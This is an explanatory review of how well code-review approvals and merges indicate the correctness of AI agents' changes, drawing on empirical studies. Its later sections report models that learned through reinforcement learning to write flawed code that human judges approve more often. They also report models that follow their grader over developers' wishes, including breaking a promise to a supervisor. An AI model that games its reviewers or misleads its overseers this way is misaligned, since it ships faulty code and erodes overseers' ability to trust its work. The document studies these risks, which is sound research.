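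The researchers picked 30 merged fixes that also changed a test. They built each program as it was before and after the fix, then ran the same operation on both versions with three sizes of input, 12 times each. They counted a fix as successful if it cut the median running time on the largest input by at least 5%, the difference was statistically clear, and the result was consistent with any figure claimed in the pull request. Eighteen fixes met this standard. Three improved running time by less than claimed. Of the other nine, six had no gain of at least 5% and three made the program slower.

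The researchers also generated tests for the changed lines and compared the outputs of the old and new versions. In 14 of the 30 fixes, the change altered behavior in a way that the description didn't mention, on inputs that the pull request's own tests didn't cover. In ten of these, the new version failed or gave a different result in normal use. One fix replaced a step-by-step search through a list of keys with a binary search. The new search was 4.8 times as fast on 600 keys, but it could miss a key if the user had added the keys in descending order, a fault that the project later repaired. Another fix let blocked clients through a rate limiter once more than 1,024 clients were active.

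The tests that came with the fixes were little help. In 17 of the 28 cases where they ran on the old code, they passed even without the fix. Only two of the 30 fixes had tests that failed on the old code for a performance reason. In four cases, the tests failed on the merged code.

If fixes that deliver less than claimed count as flawed, the label precision in this sample is at most 18 in 30, or 60%. It is lower if fixes such as the binary search, which was faster but wrong, also count as flawed. Precision may be higher for performance fixes in general, because the researchers chose fixes they could build and time in isolation, which favors small changes, whose gains disappear easily.

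Careless merging explains at least some of the failures. The owner of wavesurfer.js, an audio display library, merged a 19-line Codex fix four minutes after opening it. The fix was meant to save the results of a calculation so that zooming would not repeat it, but the code never recorded which audio the results belonged to. The program therefore kept repeating the calculation.

The content of a fix had little to do with acceptance. Projects merged 55% of fixes that changed tests and 58% of those that didn't, and rejected fixes were slightly more likely to include a measurement. The clearest difference in the code was the share of changed lines that were deletions, which was 26% in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones.

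The agent's track record in the repository mattered more. Acceptance was 37% for new agents, 51% after one to four merges, 58% after five to 19, and 70% after at least 20. It was lowest, at 31%, for agents that had submitted work to the project before but had none of it merged. The track record may partly reflect quality, since maintainers have good reason to trust an agent whose good work they have seen. But some maintainers were merging the output of agents they ran themselves, and the record may show only that they usually do so.

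In one pair of pull requests, the same code received different labels. Devin proposed deleting two lines from crewAI, a toolkit for building agents. The only response was an automated review, and Devin closed the pull request for inactivity eight days later. Four weeks after that, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines, got an approval within seven minutes, and merged the change seven minutes later.

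### Why 6 of 23 and 18 of 30 do not compare

*Merged, Not Measured* also re-ran rejected fixes. Of 30 that claimed a measured improvement, 23 would run. The claim held fully for six of those, partly for four and not at all for 13. Six of the 13 were slower than the old code, one of them by a factor of 80, and another crashed. One of the six fixes whose claims held cut the number of times a chart redraws by a factor of 37.

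The samples behind the six in 23 and the 18 in 30 differ in what the researchers selected, how they measured it and what they counted as success. Comparing the two shares therefore does not establish that maintainers can tell good fixes from bad ones. Combined with the 57% acceptance rate, the shares would give estimates for the model of about 0.75 for a and 0.41 for b, but the same differences make these estimates unreliable.

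They chose rejected fixes whose pull requests reported a measurement, and merged fixes that changed a test and were practical to run. Only ten of the 30 merged fixes included a numerical claim. They ran the rejected fixes three times per version, and an AI agent had to invent the workload for 16 of the 23. They ran the merged fixes 12 times at each of three sizes.

The standards for success also conflict. A rejected fix passed if it achieved half of the claimed improvement, or a speed-up of at least 1.2 times if it claimed no number. A fix that claims to double the speed and reliably makes the program 1.6 times as fast would therefore pass the rule for rejected fixes but fail the rule for merged ones. A fix that claims no number and makes the program 1.1 times as fast would fail the rule for rejected fixes but pass the rule for merged ones. The paper draws no conclusion from the difference.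 A real estimate of a and b would need random samples of both groups, tested under one procedure.

### Warnings in merged bug fixes

Static analysis, in which a program examines code for suspicious patterns without running it, is an easier check. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, studied 1,210 merged bug fixes from AIDev in 206 Python projects. They ran the tool SonarQube before and after each fix and counted the new warnings.

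The researchers' table shows new warnings in only 190 of the fixes, about 16%, although they describe new problems as frequent. The share was 13% for Codex, between 21% and 26% for Copilot, Cursor and Devin, and 53% for Claude Code, which had only 15 fixes in the sample. Once they allowed for the number of changed lines, the differences between agents were not statistically significant.

Of the 1,190 new warnings, 1,059 were "code smells", SonarQube's term for code that works but is hard to maintain, such as repeated text or needlessly complex functions. Another 83 flagged security-sensitive code for review. SonarQube classed only the remaining 48 as bugs, but it gave 41 of those its highest severity rating. Nearly half of the 48 were for calling a function with the wrong number of arguments, which would normally crash the program when it reached that line.

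Cynthia and colleagues treat the warnings as signs of risk rather than confirmed faults, and they did not run the code to see which ones mattered. They also had no comparable human fixes, so they could not tell whether agents add more warnings than people do. Some of the 84% of fixes with no new warnings may still be incorrect. SonarQube does not check code against a library's rules for late fees, so it would probably not have raised a warning about the fault in the late-fee change.

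### Which faults each check can find

These checks disagree partly because each can find faults that the others can't.

| Fault | Hidden tests | Maintainer's reading | Re-running on new inputs | Static analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in a case that the tests cover | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Rarely |
| Wrong result in a case nobody thought of, such as a loan across New Year | No | No | Only if the new inputs include it | Rarely |
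| Missing speed-up | Only with a strict timing test | Sometimes | Yes | No |
| Wrong number of arguments in a rarely used line | Only if a test reaches the line | Sometimes | Only if a run reaches the line | Usually |
| Duplicated or needlessly complex code | No | Yes, if they read closely | No | Partly |
| A working change that the project has no use for | No | Yes | No | No |

The last row can matter even for speed, which seems easy to measure. In one rejected fix, Copilot postponed some slow loading work and reported that a module now loaded in 13 milliseconds instead of 170. The maintainer replied that "there is always an INIT", meaning that every session would do the postponed work anyway. Timing the module alone would have confirmed the faster load but left out the postponed work.

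For the same reason, the 24.2-point gap and the nine failed speed-ups are not estimates of the same error rate. Many of the patches behind the gap were correct but unwelcome, while the failed speed-ups involve a fault that few reviewers checked for. Neither figure gives the false approval rate b. To measure b, researchers have to know which changes are flawed before reviewers see them, and the surest way is to plant the flaws.

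## How often reviewers approve flawed code

In experiments with deliberately planted faults, reviewers missed between a third and nearly all of them, depending mainly on the kind of fault and what the researchers had asked them to look for. Most of these experiments measure whether reviewers noticed the fault, which only approximates the false approval rate b. Reviewers may miss a fault but reject the change for another reason, or notice it and approve the change anyway because they think the fault is minor.

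### Planted faults in human-written code

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, had 146 people review a Java change of about 140 lines from a system that manages employees' vacations. Of the reviewers, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers didn't mention security to them. For 80 reviewers, the change contained an SQL injection vulnerability because it put user input directly into a database command, which let an attacker insert their own commands. For the other 66, it didn't check whether a number was negative, so a user could gain by entering a negative amount.

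Both faults come from trusting user input, and reviewers could spot either one from the changed lines alone. But 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection, while only 14 of 66 (21%) found the missing check. SQL injection is a well-known attack with a recognizable pattern in code, whereas noticing the missing check requires working out what a negative number would do. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug in a rare case, which reviewers generally do look for, and 76 of the 146 found it.

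The researchers then told the participants that the code had a vulnerability and invited anyone who had missed it to look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and seven found the missing check. Sixty participants never found the vulnerability in their version.

In a later experiment, *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of instructions more directly. They gave 150 people a 160-line code change for registering website users and told them to assume that it compiled and passed its tests. The change had two faults. It wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file after a database error, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, which attackers have long known how to break. One group got no further instructions. Three other groups were told that the researchers were interested in security, and two of these also worked through a security checklist,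 either a general one of 22 items or one of seven items tailored to the change.

| Fault | Instructions | Reviewers who found it | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | General review | 52 of 80 | 35% |
| Missing check on a number | General review | 14 of 66 | 79% |
| Ordinary bug in a rare case | General review | 76 of 146 | 48% |
| Password written to a log | General review | 1 of 33 | 97% |
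| MD5 | General review | 7 of 33 | 79% |
| Password written to a log | Focus on security | 19 of 41 | 54% |
| MD5 | Focus on security | 25 of 41 | 39% |
| Password written to a log | Security and general checklist | 16 of 35 | 54% |
| MD5 | Security and general checklist | 20 of 35 | 43% |
| Password written to a log | Security and tailored checklist | 19 of 41 | 54% |
| MD5 | Security and tailored checklist | 28 of 41 | 32% |

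The paper reports that security instructions made detection eight times as likely, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the share of reviewers who found MD5 rose about threefold. Adding a checklist to the instructions made no significant difference, even when the checklist was built around the two faults. Reviewers without security instructions mostly said they had concentrated on other things or lacked the knowledge. Three thought security was somebody else's job, and one of them wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment."

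At most eight of the 33 reviewers without security instructions found either fault, so at least 76% would have let both through if they had no other reason to reject the code. In the model from the first section, with q = 0.6 and a = 0.9, label precision is 79% when b = 0.35 (the miss rate for SQL injection). When b = 0.79, precision falls to 63%, only slightly better than the 60% that a project would get by merging everything.

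These groups are small, and the 95% confidence interval for seven in 33 runs from about 11% to 38%. But earlier research also found low detection. Braz and colleagues (2021) cite *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2013) as evidence that manual review caught relatively few SQL injections even when reviewers were concentrating on security.

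### Complicated code and AI labels

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) directly measured acceptance decisions in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*. On GitHub and similar sites, people can answer a review comment with a revision that exactly replaces the lines in question, and others can accept or reject it with one click. Each of 385 participants reviewed a set of changes that included such a revision. The researchers varied whether the revision was correct, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether the revision was labeled as written by a person or by an AI.

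They sorted the decisions into three patterns. "Appropriate compliance" is accepting a correct revision or rejecting an incorrect one. "Over-compliance" is accepting an incorrect revision, so its rate among incorrect revisions is b. "Under-compliance" is rejecting a correct revision, so its rate among correct revisions is 1 − a.

Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that complex code leaves people tired and unsure, which makes them more willing to accept any solution they are offered. A merge is therefore weaker evidence of quality for a complex change than for a simple one. An agent could even get a higher acceptance rate because its flawed code is harder to follow.

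The AI label had no statistically supported effect and did not clearly alter the effect of complexity. If half of the participants saw an incorrect revision, and half of those saw each label, each group had about 96 people. With acceptance near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 14 percentage points. So the experiment is decent evidence against the label having a very large effect on how often reviewers approve flawed code, but it could easily have missed a difference of five or ten points.

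*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two earlier experiments in which labels naming the code's author somewhat affected students' reviews. In the first, Huang and colleagues recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 37 students who reviewed pull requests labeled as written by a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted the machine-labeled ones slightly less often. However, the "machine" was an automated repair tool that predated today's language models, and a lower acceptance rate could reflect a decrease in *a*, *b* or both.

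In the second study, Tang and colleagues told some of 28 students that a language model had written the code they were repairing. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the students who were told searched and checked more, and repaired the code better. Repairing code takes longer than clicking "accept" and gives people more chances to act on their suspicions. This may be why a label helped here but had no clear effect on the one-click decisions that Singh and colleagues studied.

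### What reviewers say and what they do

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, who answered matching questions about pull requests by people and by AI. For the AI pull requests, 61.1% said they required more evidence and 64.9% said they had less initial trust. If some uncertainty remained, 43.9% would block approval of an AI pull request, compared with 19.4% for a human one. Respondents were also about twice as likely to count their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence for AI code as for human code (55.2% against 28.5%), and they put less weight on test coverage.

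*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a second survey with a similar result. It asked reviewers how willing they were to accept revisions that had passed the automated checks, without asking for more explanation. For every type of change, more respondents rated the AI revision lower than rated it higher. The gap was smallest for added tests (81 lower, 39 higher) and largest for refactoring, or restructuring code without changing what it does (146 lower, 21 higher). The AI question always came second and specifically mentioned additional human explanation, so the paper treats these gaps as upper bounds on the effect of authorship.

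If reviewers behaved this way, b would be lower for AI code than for human code, and a probably would be too. There is only partial evidence that they do. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, found that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code. They may have examined that code more closely, or it may have had more problems. Some of the extra rounds may not be review, since Duma and colleagues found that about a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent.

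Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, argue that reviewers are too gentle with agents. They measured how often new code repeats something that the project already has. A language model for code turned every function into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for functions that do similar things. The redundancy score of a pull request is its worst case:

score = max cos(v(f), v(g)), taken over every new function f and every existing function g,

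where v(f) is the vector for f and the cosine is near 1 when two vectors point the same way. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. But when the researchers ran an emotion classifier over review comments, the comments on agents' pull requests had higher shares of neutral, joyful and sad language, and those on people's had more anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Their explanation is that agents' code looks plausible enough for reviewers to lower their guard.

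The evidence for this is weak. The redundancy scores come from 617 pull requests to a single project, crewAI, while the comments come from 3,858 pull requests across many Python projects, so the study doesn't show that people reacted mildly to the redundant code in particular. A pull request with more new functions also has more chances to contain at least one close match. The classifier was trained on general English and may misread technical remarks, as the researchers acknowledge. It would probably label an order to fix a failing check as neutral, however unhappy the reviewer was. People may also be more polite to a bot, or less upset by it.

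Redundant code that works belongs with the changes that are correct but not worth merging, so it isn't flawed in the sense used here.

People may review less carefully on a busy day than they say they do in surveys, and matching questions about human and AI code make the responsible answer fairly obvious. But the people who answer a long questionnaire on code review may also be stricter than those who merge most of the agents' work, in which case both the surveys and the merge records could be accurate.

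### Why flaws get through

Reviewers can miss some faults because a review page shows mostly the changed lines, and these faults depend on something outside them. A duplicate function looks fine to a reviewer who doesn't know about the original. In the MD5 experiment, one participant who had been asked to look for security problems missed the fault because they assumed another part of the software could set the method.

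Business rules are an extreme case, because they may not appear anywhere in the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on programs that broke professional conventions. One program divided insurance premiums by a fixed 365 days where the convention is to use the actual number of days. Another interpolated interest rates linearly where the convention is logarithmic. The reviewers' detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the fault. They could detect a flat tax rate used in place of tax brackets, because the arithmetic itself looks suspicious. All five reviews of the interest-rate program criticized its assumption that the data was sorted, then declared the code correct. Human reviewers who know the relevant profession would presumably do better.

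A fluent description is another possible cause. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which descriptions reduced reviewers' uncertainty and were associated with whether projects merged agents' pull requests. An accurate description should raise a, since the reviewer can quickly confirm that the change does what the description claims. An inaccurate one can draw the reviewer's attention to the part of the code that works. Of the 30 merged speed-ups that *Merged, Not Measured* re-ran, 14 altered behavior that the description didn't mention. It is unclear how much inaccurate descriptions raise b, because none of the experiments above changed the description while keeping the code the same.

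Tests written by the agent can also mislead reviewers, and their effect is easier to calculate. Suppose, using invented figures, that independently written tests pass on 95% of correct changes and 30% of flawed ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that the change is correct by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding, as when the library's agent tested a return on the due date but no case involving New Year. If 80% of flawed changes now pass, a pass multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, but the reviewer sees the same green tick. A reviewer who trusts it as much as before will approve more flawed code, even if they are just as careful. Respondents to the survey by Rahman and colleagues seem to be aware of the problem, since they relied less on test coverage for AI code.

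The last cause is workload. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. Approval rates rose by 14.5 percentage points between the tenth of reviews done with the least experience and the tenth done with the most, while requests for changes fell. Reviewers also put 22% less effort into comments on specific lines, a decline that accompanied the rise in approvals. Pull requests took 3.5 times as long to get a review. The paper concludes that reviewers were approving by reflex as their queues grew.

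Three findings rule out some other explanations. The rise followed each reviewer's experience rather than the calendar, approval of human pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same period, and the median pull request did not get smaller, though size is a poor measure of how hard a change is to judge. But reviewers may also have learned which tasks an agent handles well, or how to write better instructions for it. In that case q rose, and commenting less was a sensible response. We can't distinguish a higher q from a higher b without knowing which of the approved changes were flawed.

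### Giving reviewers better help

If tired or badly placed reviewers are the problem, one remedy is to send the dangerous changes to people who know the code. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes two randomized trials of this at Meta. A language model trained on past changes estimates how likely each new change is to cause an incident once it is live. The first trial covered more than 15,000 changes in the riskiest 5%. Half of the trial was a control group, in which review went on as usual. In the treatment group, the system added a reviewer with recent experience of the files involved, and warned authors who tried to merge without approval from that person or another highly recommended reviewer. Authors could override the warning by giving a reason.

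Reviewers in the treatment group wrote more comments, and authors made more revisions. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%. In the second trial, which covered more than 5,000 risky changes, extra reviewers chosen by a new method commented 9.94% more and accepted 7.77% more.

None of these results is a count of faults. The first trial's main gain is a drop in the risk predicted by a model, which may fall because the code got safer or because it came to look more like code that had caused no trouble. The second trial counts acceptances as engagement, but an extra acceptance is an improvement only if the change deserved it. The trials are good evidence that a company can get more review from better-qualified people with almost no extra time, but they leave open whether b fell.

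An AI system can also prepare the review. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, most of them in structure or documentation and the rest in how the program worked. They asked each of the 29 participating developers, who had a median of ten years' programming experience, for three reviews: one without help, one starting from a review by the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT, and one starting from a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers had written but presented as automated. Not everyone completed all three, and the 72 completed reviews took over 40 minutes each on average.

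The developers kept 89% of the points that ChatGPT raised and mostly commented on the places it had pointed to. They found more minor problems than without help, but not more of the serious ones. Even with the perfect list, they didn't save time, because they had to check each point against the code. Newer models are far better at finding bugs, but the effect on attention may well persist. This matters for projects where an AI reviewer inspects a change and a person adds one short comment, because the person is then less likely to look for problems the AI missed.

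### AI reviewers on plausible but wrong patches

Newer AI reviewers still approve a lot of flawed code when the flaws are subtle. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude models in November 2026 on 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified, but the researchers' final labels marked only 35 as correct. The other 55 were marked wrong, mostly because they failed SWE-ABS, a stricter set of tests for the same tasks.

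Each model reviewed every patch three times, once each at low, medium and high effort. It could read the whole repository and run code, including its own tests, but it had no internet access and couldn't see the official fix. Its instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a significant functional fault, not for style. Each review had a one-hour limit, which none reached.

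| Model | Effort | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 | Correct patches accepted, of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 37 (67%) | 33 (94%) |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 26 (47%) | 33 (94%) |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 25 (45%) | 33 (94%) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 36 (65%) | 33 (94%) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 33 (60%) | 32 (91%) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 27 (49%) | 32 (91%) |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 43 (78%) | 33 (94%) |
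| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 35 (64%) | 28 (80%) |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 28 (51%) | 31 (89%) |

The two right-hand columns are estimates of b and a. For Opus at high effort, a/b is about 2, so its approval roughly doubles the odds that a patch is correct. By the researchers' count, SWE-ABS rejects about 17% of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests. If a project received that mix, 83% of its patches would be correct without any review, compared with 91% of the patches that Opus accepted at high effort. If half the incoming patches were wrong, 67.5% of the accepted patches would be correct.

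These estimates have wide margins of error. With 55 wrong patches, the 95% interval for the best b, 45%, runs from about 33% to 58%. All the patches come from one well-known project and had already passed a set of tests. Those tests filter out the faults that are easiest to catch, so b would probably be lower across all the flawed code an agent writes.

The labels are a bigger concern because AI systems did much of the labeling. A language model helped derive the SWE-ABS tests from the official fixes, and such tests can require behavior that the original bug report didn't specify. After seeing the results, the researchers rechecked all 90 labels against written rules. Language models applied the rules, the three authors checked 30 patches each, and 11 labels changed. Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, then judged whether each bug report required what the failing test checked. Of the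 patches labeled wrong, it judged that the requirement was in the bug report for six, absent for 32, and unclear for 14. The remaining three had failed no test and were wrong for other reasons. If the 32 are acceptable, many of the apparent false approvals were correct. Without those 32, too few patches remain to show that higher effort helps at all.

Memory may be a separate source of error. Given only the bug report, Opus could reproduce about two-thirds of the lines in the official fixes that weren't already in the report. It accepted 34 of 48 wrong patches (71%) in reviews where its memory of the fix seemed to decide the verdict, compared with 54 of 117 (46%) in the others. Those 48 patches may have been harder, and Opus again classified the reviews itself. But a reviewer that recognizes the general shape of a fix might stop checking the details, which would be a reason to distrust AI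 reviews of well-known open-source code in particular.

Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, whose product has a second model review code before it reaches the repository. They concluded that no setting they tried was a strong gate against flawed code, which does little to support the product.

### From volunteers to maintainers

Laboratory reviewers differ from maintainers in ways that both raise and lower b. Braz and colleagues wrote new code for their experiments so that no participant would already know it. Maintainers know their own code, which should help them most with duplicated functions, project conventions and rules that appear nowhere in the change. It should help less with a broken password method or a missing check on a number, which look the same in any project. Maintainers also have to deal with the consequences of what they merge, while the volunteers' only reward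 was a five-dollar donation to charity.

On the other hand, the volunteers were probably more attentive than the average person who merges an agent's work. Of the 522 people who opened the password experiment, only 165 finished it, and the researchers had asked everyone to take the task as seriously as possible. Each volunteer reviewed one change, with no others waiting, and that change always contained a fault. A maintainer who has just approved 20 good changes may not search the next one very hard. Many merges also have no second reader, so rates measured in a laboratory don't apply to them.

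The differences between conditions should therefore carry over to real projects better than the rates themselves. Familiar faults are probably still easier to find than unfamiliar ones, and complicated code probably makes review harder for maintainers too. But 79% is not a sound estimate of b for a real project.

The SWE-bench experiment in the previous section gives the closest thing to a rate for maintainers. They judged hardly any of the patches that had failed the hidden tests to be acceptable, so b was close to zero for these patches, if the tests were right to fail them. So people who know their code and are paid to read it carefully can be very good at spotting faults that tests would catch anyway. But a project most needs the maintainer's judgment for faults that pass every test, like the one in the late-fee change, and the high miss rates in this section come mostly from such faults.

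## What happens when models are trained on approval

In most of the experiments with planted faults, the flawed code had not been optimized to get past a reviewer. Training a model on approval does adapt its output to the people who judge it. The model may learn to write correct code more often, but it may also learn to write flawed code that people are less likely to reject.

### How approval can rise without correctness

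The case for the second outcome has two premises. The first is that approval depends partly on features other than correctness, which was true long before coding agents. *Merged, Not Measured* cites Tsay and colleagues, who found in 2014 that an author's history with a project and social ties to its maintainers raised acceptance more than the presence of tests did. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that developers were more likely to accept suggestions in the editor if they and their projects had accepted more suggestions in the past.

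Training on approval can exploit only features that the model controls, such as the length of a suggestion, the wording of a description, or how a program behaves on the inputs people are likely to try. It can't exploit a developer's history or social ties, because the model can't change them. Descriptions may be one feature it can exploit. *Merged, Not Measured* also cites a 2024 study of 18,256 pull requests with Copilot-generated descriptions, which found that projects merged these pull requests more often and reviewed them faster.

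The other premise is that training strengthens whatever raises approval. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each output receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm makes the high-reward outputs more likely. If the reward is 1 for an approved change and 0 for a rejected one, an approved change gets the same reinforcement whether it is correct or flawed.

So approval can rise without any gain in correctness. Suppose the library's agent learns from the maintainer's merges. The share of correct changes, q, and the chance that the maintainer accepts a correct change, a, stay at 0.6 and 0.9. But the agent's flawed changes now look tidier and work on the inputs the maintainer usually tries, so the false approval rate, b, rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The last column shows an agent that reaches the same acceptance rate by writing better code.

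| Of 100 changes | Before training | Flawed code is more convincing | More of the code is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct changes submitted | 60 | 60 | 73 |
| Correct changes accepted | 54 | 54 | 66 |
| Flawed changes accepted | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| Acceptance rate | 66% | 74% | 74% |
| Label precision | 82% | 73% | 89% |

In the middle column, all eight additional merges are flawed, although the maintainer is as careful as before.

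In the same model, acceptance is qa + (1 − q)b, so raising q by one point adds a − b, or 0.6 points, while raising b by one point adds 1 − q, or 0.4 points. Improving correctness raises acceptance more at the start, but the two gains are equal once b reaches 0.5. For an agent that is already right 90% of the time, raising b by one point adds only 0.1 points. Persuasion therefore raises acceptance most when the agent is often wrong, although these figures leave out how hard each improvement is to learn.

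### Ten students judge a trained model

The best-known test of this argument is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). They used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test. They first trained a seven-billion-parameter model to imitate reference solutions, then applied reinforcement learning on 2,165 problems.

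Ten students with Python experience judged programs that the model wrote before and after the reinforcement learning, for a sample of 250 problems. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. They earned more for correct judgments, didn't know which version of the model had written a program, and never saw the same problem twice.

After the model was trained, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more programs, but correctness barely improved. The share of wrong judgments rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and the false approval rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. If correctness had not changed at all, an equal rise in approvals and errors would mean that practically all the extra approvals went to incorrect programs, as in the middle column of the library example.

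Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rate only on problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise does not come from the trained version failing on different problems. The sample included about 100 such problems, which gives the 18.3-point rise a margin of error of roughly 13 points. Error rates rose for nine of the ten students, and a test across students was just significant (p = 0.049). The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not making less effort.

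Training also changed the programs. Before training, an incorrect program typically failed the first test a student wrote, but afterwards incorrect programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests. They also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so students who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on those tests. They contained fewer of the mistakes students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one pair of incorrect programs, the version from before training passed 58.3% of the APPS tests and had a short checking function in which the error was easy to find. The trained version passed only 26.8%, but its nested loops were hard to read and it passed every test the student tried.

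The main limit of the experiment is that the training for code used no human approval. There were too few human judgments of programs to train on, so Wen and colleagues set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest APPS tests. They chose this substitute after a pilot in which people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with the students' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between students and higher than the 0.49 for the full set of tests. The reward therefore approximates the judgment of a hurried student, while a maintainer who knows the project and reads for design may have quite different weaknesses.

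In a control condition, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs only for passing all the tests. Correctness improved, and the false approval rate rose far less. This suggests that the weak reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the damage.

### Cut-off prompts and a partial replication

Wen and colleagues ran a second experiment on questions about long stories, with similar results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, traced much of that result to the experiment's setup. The training code had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the model that assigned the rewards never saw the stories. With full stories, a newer model and a few other changes, training on the same kind of human preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the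 stories again, the newer model learned little beyond guessing.

The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. Its code truncated roughly a third of the prompts and limited each answer to 384 tokens. The answer limit could have rewarded dense programs, so some of the unreadable code may have had nothing to do with human approval. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study, but they wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the programming result. The control model, which was trained on all the tests, also counts against that explanation because it presumably had the same limits and misled people much less.

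In their reply, published with the critique, Wen and colleagues argued that the setup was realistic because many training systems cut long inputs and people often judge answers without time to read the source. Some code review happens under similar conditions. But the re-run shows how much the result depends on whether the model can find the right answer. The model could improve its score only by sounding convincing when the story was missing, but being right helped more when the story was included.

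The programming model was in between. It received most of its problems in full, but Chandna and colleagues found that it solved only about 35% of them before reinforcement learning. Today's agents solve far harder problems, so on routine work they should gain less from convincing mistakes, though people also give them harder work.

### Models that follow their grader

More recent evidence concerns the second premise, that training strengthens whatever earns the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores outputs during training.

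In one experiment, two copies of a model were trained on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that favors list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and a community of developers who prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. In both sets, the developers more often merged code in the style they preferred, so the style more likely to be merged was never the one the grader favored. If a model follows the grader, its code should switch styles when the grader's preference is reversed.

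Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that had no safety training, using three neutral style choices and 14 coding evaluations. On average, later stages favored the grader more strongly when it conflicted with the developers, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Results changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

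In another test, the model could either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to complete a coding task. A late-stage model broke the promise 87% of the time after seeing documents in which the grader rewarded completion, and 9% after seeing documents in which it rewarded honesty. For an early-stage model, the figures were 40% and 24%. The 87% was close to the late-stage model's rate before it had seen any documents, so most of the effect came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty.

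These were unreleased training stages, the beliefs were artificial, and, most importantly, the grader was a program rather than a person. The results make it more plausible that a model trained on merges would learn what a particular reviewer checks and neglect the rest, but they don't demonstrate it. They also give one reason to include human decisions in training, because a model rewarded only by an automated grader may follow it even where users want something else.

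### Rewarding the Tab key

Several companies already train on acceptance or select models by it. The clearest account comes from Cursor, whose editor SpaceX has since renamed Grok Build, according to Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*. For the completion model Tab, Jackson and colleagues illustrate the reward with simple values: +0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

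0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

If an accepted suggestion gets a reward of 0.75 and a rejected one gets -0.25, showing a suggestion is worthwhile only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of -0.15. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

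The threshold applies to acceptance, not correctness. If users accept 30% of flawed suggestions, showing a suggestion that is certain to be flawed still has an expected reward of +0.05, so training favors showing it. The threshold removes such suggestions only if users accept fewer than 25% of them. The 30% is a hypothetical figure, and Tab users may well accept more or fewer flawed suggestions.

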